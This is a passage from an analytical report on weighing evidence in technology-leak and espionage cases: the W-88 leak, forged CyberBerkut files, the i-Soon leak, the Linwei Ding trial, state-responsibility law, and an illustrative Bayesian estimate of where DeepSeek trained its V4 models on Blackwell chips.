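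Bellows's team rejected the claim that racial bias explained the choice, and it thought that Lee did deserve investigation. Its main complaint was that nobody had established how many other people could have been the source. To see how much this matters, suppose the evidence against one employee, such as contacts with Chinese scientists, is 50 times as likely if he leaked the data as if he didn't. If 50 people had the data and all were equally suspect at first, the probability that he was the leaker is about 51%. If 5,000 people had it, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1%.

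Agents who searched Lee's files in 1999 found that he had copied large amounts of secret weapons data, some of it in 1997. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. They never charged him with passing the W-88 data to China. The copying was a serious offence, but what he did in 1997 can't explain how information got into a document from 1988.

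In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox went further than the document allowed when it declared that China "has stolen" design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview*. The document supports only the claim that classified data had reached China, perhaps as early as 1988. The data could have come from a spy, a careless conversation or a lost booklet. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticised the theft allegations in a chapter of Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), *The Cox Committee Report*.

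An AI lab that finds its weights on a server in Shenzhen knows that the file got out, but an employee's suspicious behaviour is weak evidence that they were responsible until the lab knows how many others had a copy.

### Forged lines in stolen files

The W-88 document seems to have contained true information. Other releases mix forged pages with genuine ones, which make the forgeries look credible. On 7 October 2016 David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Kremlin, typed his password into a fake Google page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacker group, published some of his files.

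*Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton et al., 2017), from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, compares the published files with Satter's originals. Several files showed no sign of changes, but somebody had rewritten a report on an investigative journalism project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty. The published version listed 24 and left out most mentions of the broadcaster, so the project looked like a secret campaign across the Russian media. Many of the additions featured the work of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which made him appear to be taking foreign money. Russian state media then presented the document as evidence of a CIA plot.

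A reporter without the original would have had trouble catching this. CyberBerkut had posted the document as screenshots, so there were no metadata. The forger had changed the dates and totals to fit the longer list, so the document was internally consistent. Checking outside records would have misled the reporter, because nearly all the added articles were real. Their existence did not show that Satter's project had paid for them. The one visible flaw was an article that the forger said would appear in the newspaper Vedomosti two or three days later, and Hulcoop and colleagues found no sign that it ever did.

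The forger of an earlier set was less careful. CyberBerkut had released files stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-maker founded by George Soros, with Navalny's anti-corruption foundation added to the lists of grants. In one file, a sum of money appeared in the column for approval dates. In another, the forger had changed "news site" to "news sites" but left the "an" in front of it. The website DC Leaks later published unaltered copies of the same files. The foundations, which help fund the Citizen Lab, also supplied originals, but the funding relationship matters little here because anyone could compare the two published versions.

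Hulcoop and colleagues proved the forgery but not who committed it. Someone broke into Satter's account from a server in Romania that also hosted the fake Google page, and the campaign resembled others that researchers had linked to Russia. Hulcoop's team found no conclusive evidence tying the campaign to a particular Russian agency, and did not know how the files got from Satter's inbox to CyberBerkut.

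Checking a few files doesn't authenticate the rest. Suppose a leak contains 500 files, of which a forger has altered 10, and a newspaper checks 20 at random. It has about a two-in-three chance of picking no altered files. It would do better to start with the line it wants to print and ask the company the files came from for the original of that page. The company may refuse, because calling one line false would seem to confirm the others.

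### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor also known as Anxun, on GitHub. They included staff chats, sales brochures, and lists of contracts with Chinese police and security agencies. The poster highlighted employees' complaints about pay, which suggests an unhappy insider, though someone posing as one would have done the same.

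Nobody outside the company had originals to compare, so the checking relied on other evidence:

- Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the leak was real and that the company and the police were investigating it.
- Security researchers found internet addresses in the files that they had already linked to hacking campaigns, including one against Tibetan groups that the Citizen Lab had described in 2019.
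- Chinese court records showed a contract dispute between i-Soon and Chengdu 404, another hacking contractor, which the chats also mentioned.
- The chats ran to thousands of messages about unpaid bills, office quarrels and failed sales, which would be very laborious to invent.

The employees' confirmation is the best evidence of these. Some of the matching addresses were already public, so a forger could have copied them from the researchers' reports. An address that researchers had seen but never published would be much better evidence.

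In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with hacking. The charges are consistent with the leaked files, but investigators may have used those files as a lead, so the charges are not necessarily independent evidence that the files are authentic.

Even if every file is genuine, different files support different claims. A sales brochure may advertise a tool that never worked, and a contract shows that a police bureau agreed to pay, but not that the hacking succeeded. The contracts are still unusually useful for attribution because they name the government customer.

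### Nvidia's records on DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) used Nvidia records in its letter to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026. Nvidia supplied the records after the committee asked for documents about DeepSeek, so they were not leaked. Forgery is very unlikely, since a company that gives Congress false records risks prosecution. But the letter contains only a few phrases from the records, chosen by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, so readers can't see who wrote them or when.

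Moolenaar writes that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quotes an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek's V3 model needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". That sentence appears word for word in the summary of the technical report on V3 that DeepSeek published in December 2024, and DeepSeek uses the co-design phrase there to describe its own work. Nvidia's staff may well have helped, but neither quotation is evidence of it, because Nvidia seems to have taken both from DeepSeek's report.

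The records also do not independently confirm DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours. Dividing it by the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days, which is plausible for a training run. But DeepSeek supplied both numbers, so the division shows only that its account is internally consistent.

These quotations also don't support an accusation of smuggling, because they concern the H800, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until the October 2023 rule. Moolenaar says that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips, but he cites his own committee's April 2025 report for that, not the Nvidia records. He quotes no invoice, serial number or shipping date, and he doesn't accuse Nvidia of an unlicensed shipment.

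Another quotation concerns Nvidia's proposal to offer DeepSeek's model to business customers as a ready-made package. Nvidia publicly launched such a package in January 2025, so the quotation is easy to confirm but reveals little that outsiders didn't know.

The timing fits the committee's aims. Moolenaar wrote thirteen days after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, and he urged the Commerce Department to enforce the new conditions strictly even if that stopped the sales altogether. He argued that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer and had no way to know otherwise, so exporters' promises about military use were worth little. Jensen Huang had said in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips. For DeepSeek's alleged military ties, Moolenaar relies on Chinese procurement records cited in a Jamestown Foundation report,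 so checking that claim should begin with those records.

### Tenders and research papers

When Chinese public bodies buy equipment, they often publish several notices, and each supports a different claim.

| Document | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | The buyer wanted a particular Nvidia chip, or used it to describe the performance it wanted | Whether anybody supplied one |
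| Award notice | A named supplier promised to deliver at a stated price | Whether the supplier had the chips or could get them |
| Completion notice | The buyer accepted a delivery | Which chips arrived, and when they entered China |
| Research paper | The authors say they used the chip | Where it was, who owned it, and when |

The tenders that Reuters found in January 2024 included both requests for chips and notices of completed purchases. A military body in the eastern city of Wuxi had asked for three of the older A100s in October 2023, and for one H100 the following January. Its requests show that somebody in the Chinese military wanted the chips after the ban. Many of the universities in the tenders had also published notices that their purchases were complete, which are much better evidence of delivery. Harbin Institute of Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2020, reportedly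 bought six A100s in May 2023.

A completed purchase is stronger evidence of an unlicensed transfer for some chip models than for others. Chinese buyers could get the A100 lawfully from 2020 until the autumn of 2022, so six A100s bought in 2023 may have come from a dealer's old stock. Nvidia began shipping the H100 at about the time the export controls started, so an H100 that arrived in 2024 is unlikely to have come from old stock.

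Prices can help check whether a promised delivery was realistic. Suppose an award notice lists a price of 600,000 yuan, about $85,000, for a server with eight H100s. That is less than a third of what Lui allegedly paid for each server in the Earthmade case, so the supplier probably could not deliver it.

Research papers record the use of chips but not their purchase. An engineer at a military university who writes that a model "was trained on eight H100s" usually has no reason to lie, and wrote the sentence before any investigator asked. The chips must also have been used before the paper was published. But a paper may list authors from several institutions, and the chips could belong to any of them or to a cloud company. Authors who know that investigators read their papers can also omit the type of chip, so a drop in papers naming Nvidia chips would not show that Chinese laboratories had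 stopped using them.

A tender and a research paper are stronger evidence together than either is alone. If an institute's tender requests two servers with eight H100s each and its staff later describe an experiment on sixteen H100s, the servers probably arrived. The institute wrote the tender to attract suppliers and the paper to report results, so neither is a copy of the other. Neither would identify who got the servers past American export controls, and the award notice would identify only the last dealer in the chain.

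## Know-how carried by people, and links to a government

Know-how leaves a company in copied files or in an employee's head. Nearly everything prosecutors have proved concerns files, because copying usually shows up in the company's logs and remembering does not. Trade secret law protects particular information that its owner keeps confidential, not general experience, so an engineer who has spent four years making thousands of chips work together may sell that skill to a new employer. A memorised formula can still be a stolen secret, but proving the theft requires showing that the new employer knew something it could have learned only from the old one, for example because the same odd mistake appears in both companies' designs.

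### The files Linwei Ding copied

Linwei (Leon) Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents to a personal cloud account. Within a year he had copied 1,255 of them, about 14,000 pages by the government's estimate, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

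The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, its machines built around GPUs, the software that joins thousands of these chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. News reports also mention the 500 files counted in the first indictment, from 2024, and 2,000 pages of material containing trade secrets, which the Justice Department gives as a minimum.

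The main evidence against Ding was his transfers of files out of Google's network, since his job allowed him to read such documents and a log of what he opened would have proved little. In early December 2023 Google noticed an upload that he had made from China. He told an investigator that he had made it to keep proof of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. Google's staff then searched his older activity and found the earlier uploads, but only because the company still had logs from nineteen months before. The FBI later found the same files in his account.

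Door records showed Ding's badge being used to enter a Google building in California on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning the badge, and the colleague said Ding had requested this. An investigator with only the badge log would have concluded that somebody else had been using Ding's account in China.

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued mainly that the documents were not legally trade secrets. His lawyer told jurors that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

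Prosecutors never charged an export offence, so the case did not settle whether any of the files needed a licence. Because Ding had become a permanent US resident in 2021, Google made no "deemed export" to China by showing him its designs in California.

### Theft and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Both involve knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret, and they differ mainly in whom the thief means to help.

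| | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets | Section 1831, economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| What prosecutors must prove about the thief's mind | Intent to give somebody that benefit, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit the foreign state |
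| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

A "foreign instrumentality" can be a company if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. A thief who intends to help a state-owned chipmaker can therefore commit economic espionage even if no ministry is involved.

Ding tried to have the espionage counts thrown out before the trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had handed nothing over. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute requires neither, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports. He also held that a benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to help the Chinese state rather than make money from an opportunity the state was offering. He said prosecutors would have to prove a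 benefit to the government, not just to China as a country.

### What Ding intended, and when

The charges covered thefts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. Most of the exhibits about the Chinese government were from months later.

| Exhibit | Date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Emails offering Ding the post of chief technology officer at Rongshu, a Beijing start-up | June 2022 | A private motive |
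| Application to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, for Ding's own company, Zhisuan | May 2023 | A private motive |
| Slides for investors citing Chinese government policy on AI | November 2023 | Awareness of what Beijing wanted |
| Zhisuan memo on selling to government agencies and universities | 14 December 2023 | A wish for state customers |
| Application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai | December 2023 | A promise to "help China" catch up in computing power |

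The talent application sounds the most damaging, but applicants have good reason to flatter the sponsor. China's talent programmes offer salaries, grants or laboratory space to attract people who have worked in research abroad, and applicants may play up their value to the country much as a start-up that wants a defence grant in the United States will mention national security. Ding was also promoting himself at the investor conference in November. The Wire China describes a slide on which he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems of that size.

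On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that no trial evidence suggested that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. By the last months of 2023, he found, Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which was too late to show what Ding had wanted when he copied the files. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes the judge calling it a "rare criminal trial" in which the jury convicted despite insufficient evidence on one element.

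Prosecutors had argued that Ding conceived the whole plan as early as May 2022, and pointed out that he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023. That download was close in time to the memo and the talent application. Downloading is one of the acts the statute forbids, so a charge based on it might have given those exhibits weight. But the judge found that the government had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Even if it had, the government might have lost if the judge still thought Ding was only hoping for customers.

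#### What officials said after the verdict

When the jury convicted Ding, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. "On behalf of" suggests that somebody in Beijing had asked for them. The indictment alleged only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the government, and the judge rejected even that on review. Rozhavsky later made a similar claim about Greg Lui's servers in the Earthmade case.

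The evidence of a link to a government was stronger against Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, than against Ding. A court convicted Chung in 2009 on six counts under section 1831, among others, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *USA v. Dongfan Chung* (Graber, 2011). People in China's state aviation industry had sent Chung lists of technical questions, and he had sent back answers. His letters went back decades, so timing was an issue in his case too. But they showed that he already had a relationship with officials when he kept the documents, whereas Ding's contact with the state was mostly a plan.

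#### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the seven thefts, followed by two years of supervision. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, as Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

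The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 both appeals were still open, and Ding stood convicted of trade secret theft but acquitted by a judge of economic espionage.

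On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The law it used covers foreign parties that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, so officials did not have to show a link to the Chinese government. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to the Straits Times article *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, Ding had signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. These accounts could both be true if the affiliate never paid, and it may not have, because the FBI searched Ding's home less than seven weeks later. Bank records would show whether it did. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions.

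### A state-owned chipmaker

Prosecutors in Ding's case proved the theft but not the link to a government. In a case about memory chips, the reverse happened. In 2018 a grand jury indicted Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker backed by Fujian's provincial government, and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) of Taiwan on charges of taking designs from the American company Micron. Prosecutors said that engineers had left Micron's Taiwanese operation for UMC with hundreds of confidential files, and that UMC used them to develop a chip for Jinhua to make.

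UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. In return the government dropped the economic espionage charge against it, so the plea did not establish a benefit to China. Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and the judge acquitted it in February 2024, as Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reports. She found too little proof that Jinhua itself had misappropriated Micron's secrets. Jinhua's state backing was hardly in doubt, but a provincial government's funding of its factory did not prove that the company had stolen anything.

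Another case with a state-owned defendant ended without any ruling on guilt. In July 2026, after fifteen years, the Justice Department dropped charges against Pangang, a Chinese steel and titanium group, and cannot bring them again. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* calls the decision noteworthy.

### From shared nationality to direct control

Accusers call companies "linked to" the Chinese state on the basis of very different facts. The links below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much each adds to a claim that a government was behind a particular transfer.

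| Link | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared nationality | Ding's Chinese citizenship | Almost nothing, since more than a billion people have it |
| Subsidy | DJI's recognition as a national technology centre | The state wants the company to do well |
| State ownership | Fujian Jinhua, Pangang | Officials may be able to give orders, and the state shares in the gains |
| Military customers | DeepSeek, according to a US official | The armed forces get something from the company's work |
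| Tasking | The letters to Chung; i-Soon's contracts with police bureaus | Officials asked for the work |
| Direct control | Wuhan XRZ, a company accused of hacking | The company acts for the agency that runs it |

The order is only a rough guide. A state-owned steelworks may have no contact with spy agencies, while a private hacking firm may work only for them. A military customer is better evidence that the state benefited from a transfer than that it requested one. If an army institute buys two smuggled servers from a dealer, for example, the dealer may have imported them long before the institute asked for them.

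Nationality also calls for caution, because investigators can give it weight without noticing. During Ding's case, Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

The example of direct control is an accusation. In March 2024 the US Treasury called Wuhan XRZ a front company for China's Ministry of State Security, according to IBNS's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* (2024). If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the state directed the company, because the company exists to do the ministry's work.

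### Instruction and effective control

International law has its own tests for when a state is responsible for what private people do. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained, armed and helped to organise the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government and had committed atrocities. The court held that even "preponderant or decisive" American participation did not make the atrocities American acts. They would have been American acts only if the United States had had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the rebels.

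In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the specific conduct, so general influence over a company is not enough. The commission's commentary adds that owning a company does not by itself make its acts the state's.

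In 1999 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal proposed a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility. Even this test would require a state to help plan a group's activities as well as pay for them.

If a ministry emailed a cloud company in Hangzhou, "Obtain 64 B200 servers through your Malaysian contact," the company's purchase would meet the test of instruction. The purchase would not meet the test if the ministry had only given the company a grant for "advanced computing" and the company had chosen to spend it on smuggled servers.

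Public evidence in AI cases almost never includes such an email. Ding's exhibits showed that he hoped for state customers. The September 2026 American advisory on distillation claims only that six Chinese companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not show that the government ordered their actions. Indictments of chip brokers so far describe them as traders working for profit. Awareness can still matter, because states have a duty not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. But it is doubtful that a Chinese dealer who resells an American server violates any right of the United States under international law, as opposed to an American regulation.

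That doubt limits how useful these tests are. They determine whether China broke an obligation to another state, and no treaty obliges China to enforce American export rules. The nearest thing is a political promise from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. "Knowingly support" is a much lower standard than effective control, and a grant to a known thief might meet it. The promise covers only hacking, so it would apply to weights stolen that way but not to smuggled servers.

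Section 1831 and Article 8 can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same theft. A thief who copies chip designs for a ministry that knows nothing about it commits economic espionage under Section 1831, but the state isn't responsible under Article 8. If the ministry orders the theft through a middleman who tells the thief that the customer is a private start-up, the state may be responsible, but the thief has committed only ordinary trade secret theft.

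### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

On 23 June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official as saying that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and related defence bodies, and that it had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also accused it of passing user data to Beijing's surveillance apparatus and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Reuters could not independently verify the claims.

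DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia did not address the military claims in its reply.

Outsiders can look for the records behind the 150 mentions, but the mentions don't show whether DeepSeek supplied the PLA or the PLA simply downloaded its model. DeepSeek publishes its weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so a PLA hospital or a contractor can run the model without DeepSeek knowing. A tender might ask for "a server able to run DeepSeek", much as another might ask for a computer that runs Linux. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot from Meta's Llama. Meta said that the use was unauthorised, and nobody concluded that Meta was supporting the PLA. Voluntary help is much more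 likely in DeepSeek's case, because a Chinese company can lawfully sell to its own armed forces.

If the claim about technology services is true, DeepSeek had military customers. A contract, an invoice, or an award notice naming the company as the supplier would show this. The official also said DeepSeek acted "willingly", which is a claim about motive and would need messages or witnesses to support it.

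| Part of the claim | Evidence that would establish it | Strongest link to the state it could show |
|---|---|---|
| PLA records mention DeepSeek | The records | None, if the PLA only downloaded the model |
| DeepSeek served PLA institutes | A contract or proof of payment | Military customers |
| DeepSeek passed on user data | Network records, or an order from an agency | Tasking, if an agency asked for it |
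| DeepSeek used shell companies to seek chips | Purchase orders and ownership records | None by itself |

Even if all four parts were true, they would not show that the Chinese government told DeepSeek to obtain restricted chips. They would still matter for licensing, because American rules restrict sales to companies that support military uses, whether or not an army controls them. The House committee's letter of January 2026 made this point and also relied on procurement records. An exporter could reasonably refuse to sell to DeepSeek on evidence too weak to show that Beijing runs the company.

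### Does the line between firm and state matter in China?

Many American officials see little value in this kind of sorting. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government tries to make civilian technology serve the armed forces and military technology serve civilian uses. The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies. On this view, a private Chinese AI lab could not refuse a request from the army, so it matters little whether the army has made one yet.

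Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that large Chinese companies, whether state-owned or private, are alike in the ways that matter most, such as access to state support, closeness to power and willingness to carry out official policy. If they are right, a register that shows only private shareholders is poor evidence that a company is independent of the state.

Others think officials have mistaken China's ambitions for what it has achieved. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), describe a policy that Chinese leaders were struggling to carry out, partly because the state defence industry protected its business from private rivals. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argues, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), that critics read too much into the law's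 general wording. But he also thinks the security services hardly need a statute to pressure someone, so his argument offers little reassurance about Chinese companies.

Much of this disagreement arises because people are trying to decide different things. An official deciding whether to approve a sale has to predict where a chip could end up, so it matters a great deal that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse its government. Someone attributing a past transfer needs facts that would be different if the government had not been involved. The legal duty to cooperate applies either way, so it doesn't help here, just as it didn't help in Alice Huang's case.

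Beijing's behaviour also fits badly with the idea that the state directs everything its AI companies do. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 and held up H200s in Hong Kong in 2026 while, judging by their model weights, Chinese developers were using Blackwells. Officials may have wanted most companies to buy Chinese chips and a few favoured labs to have the best American ones. Or the labs may have bought what they needed without telling anyone. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

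## Combining the evidence in one case: DeepSeek and Blackwell chips

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. By the end of that year the public had three pieces of evidence that it made them on Blackwell chips: a press report, a statement by an unnamed official, and the hardware trace in the published weights. To find out how far they support the claim that the chips were in China, an investigator can list the possible explanations, give each a starting probability, and revise the probabilities with each piece of evidence. Three explanations cover the possibilities:

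- Chips in China. DeepSeek used at least some Blackwells inside China. The US government never approved sales of Blackwell chips there, so no licence would have covered them.
- Chips abroad. DeepSeek used Blackwells only in other countries, most likely by renting them.
- No Blackwell. DeepSeek made the models on older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips or something else.

### Bayes' rule

The standard method for these revisions is Bayes' rule. The analyst multiplies each explanation's current probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

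Two explanations are easier to compare as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the chips are equally likely to be in China or abroad (odds of 1 to 1), and an official's statement is five times as probable if they are in China. The statement raises the odds that they are in China to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The result depends only on the ratio, so it is the same whether officials would make such a statement 50% of the time in one case and 10% in the other, or 5% and 1%. This helps because nobody knows how often officials talk to reporters.

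### The starting probabilities

Every probability in this calculation is invented to show how the evidence combines. The calculation starts with 35% for Blackwell chips in China, 35% for Blackwell chips abroad and 30% for no Blackwell chips.

An even split between China and abroad is reasonable because Chinese companies have used both routes. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that they get round the chip controls through smuggling networks and also through cloud services. Either supply was far larger than DeepSeek needed. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Malaysia alone imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in those two years, according to Epoch AI data cited by Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. DePue's best estimates for the two V4 models add up to between 3,000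 and 4,000 chips. (Fernholz also attributes to Epoch AI a figure of two million smuggled chips, which is above the top of the range in Epoch AI's own report.)

Some readers may think that renting was the more natural choice. MeriTalk describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and Tom's Hardware mentions a recent deal between Tencent and the American company Oracle. Readers persuaded by this could start with 25% for chips in China and 45% for chips abroad.

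### The calculation

| Explanation | Start | Probability of the trace | After the trace | Probability of the official's statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | 35% | 0.8 | 49.7% | 0.5 | 83.2% |
| Chips abroad | 35% | 0.8 | 49.7% | 0.1 | 16.6% |
| No Blackwell | 30% | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

For the trace, multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 for chips in China, the same for chips abroad, and 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 for no Blackwell. The total is 0.563, so chips in China and chips abroad each have a probability of 0.28 ÷ 0.563, or 49.7%.

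A Blackwell produces the same starting values in any country, so the trace is equally probable in China and abroad. That probability is 0.8 rather than 1 because ordinary engineering sometimes erases the trace. The 0.01 is far higher than the probability of an accidental match because it allows for an undiscovered mistake in DePue's method, and outsiders had repeated little of his work by mid-November.

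The trace nearly eliminates the no-Blackwell explanation but leaves the other two tied. The official's statement then breaks the tie.

Applying the evidence in a different order gives the same result. The official spoke to Reuters in February 2026, nine months before DePue published. A reader who did the calculation then would have reached 73% for chips in China, and the trace would have raised that to 83% in November. All of that rise came from the no-Blackwell explanation, which dropped from 12.5% to almost nothing. The trace did not add support for the official's account of where the chips were, because chips in China were five times as likely as chips abroad both before and after it.

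V4-Pro's trace may hint that the chips were outside China, because it matches the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia sells these largely in cabinets of 72 chips, which are harder to smuggle than eight-chip servers. If that made the trace less probable in China, say 0.6 against 0.8, the final figure would be 79% instead of 83%. However, Bloomberg found a lender's filing that places a GB300 cabinet in Shanghai, which weakens this inference somewhat.

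### When two reports count as one

In December 2025, two months before the official spoke, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. Suppose that this report, like the official's statement, had a probability of 0.5 if the chips were in China and 0.1 otherwise. If the two are independent, the report multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 1, and the probability that the chips were in China rises to 96%. If both came from the same intelligence, the report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 83%.

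Two reports are independent here if, wherever the chips really were, one report would not make the other more likely. Suppose the chips were in Malaysia and an American analyst wrongly concluded that they were in China. That mistake could have reached both The Information's sources and the official. The calculation should therefore use the chance that the official would make a wrong statement given that The Information had already made the same mistake, which would be well above 10%. If that chance is 25%, the probability that the chips were in China is 91%. If it is 50%, the probability is back to 83%.

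The details of the two accounts are some evidence that they had different sources. The Information described dismantled servers and, according to Kasanmascheff, about 2,000 chips. The official named Inner Mongolia and predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical signs. But two people who had read the same file could have remembered different parts of it. Reporters normally check this by asking each source how they know, and the official refused to say.

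The figure of 2,000 chips is also close to DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro, 2,000 to 2,500. The match is weak evidence, because DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048 chips for its earlier model V3, and anyone making up a number would probably have chosen one close to that. Also, 2,000 chips of one kind would not account for both V4 models, which DeepSeek started on two different kinds of Blackwell system.

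### How often the official would be wrong

The calculation assumes a 10% chance that the official would have spoken this way if the chips had been abroad. If that chance were 30%, the odds would fall from 5:1 to 5:3, and the probability that the chips were in China would be about 62%.

There are good arguments for the higher figure. The official called the location only "likely" and, being unnamed, would face few consequences for a mistake. US intelligence could have correctly established that DeepSeek had Blackwells without establishing where they were, and an official who knew how common smuggling was might have guessed the location. Two points count against the higher figure. Inner Mongolia is a specific place to name, and an official who wanted tighter controls could have used rented chips abroad to argue for ending remote access, without claiming the chips were in China.

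| Change to the assumptions | Chips in China |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| The press report is independent | 96% |
| The press report is partly independent (25% instead of 10%) | 91% |
| The official would say the same 30% of the time with the chips abroad | 62% |
| Start with 25% for China and 45% for abroad | 73% |
| The trace is ten times as probable without any Blackwell | 82% |
| Ignore both the official and the press report | 50% |

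Making the trace ten times weaker lowers the estimated probability by about one percentage point, and a perfect trace would raise it by less than one. The estimate changes much more with the reader's assumptions about the unnamed sources and the habits of Chinese companies. The weights are about as good evidence of the chip generation as anyone could ask for, but the evidence of where the chips were comes from sources that outsiders cannot check.

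### What DeepSeek has said

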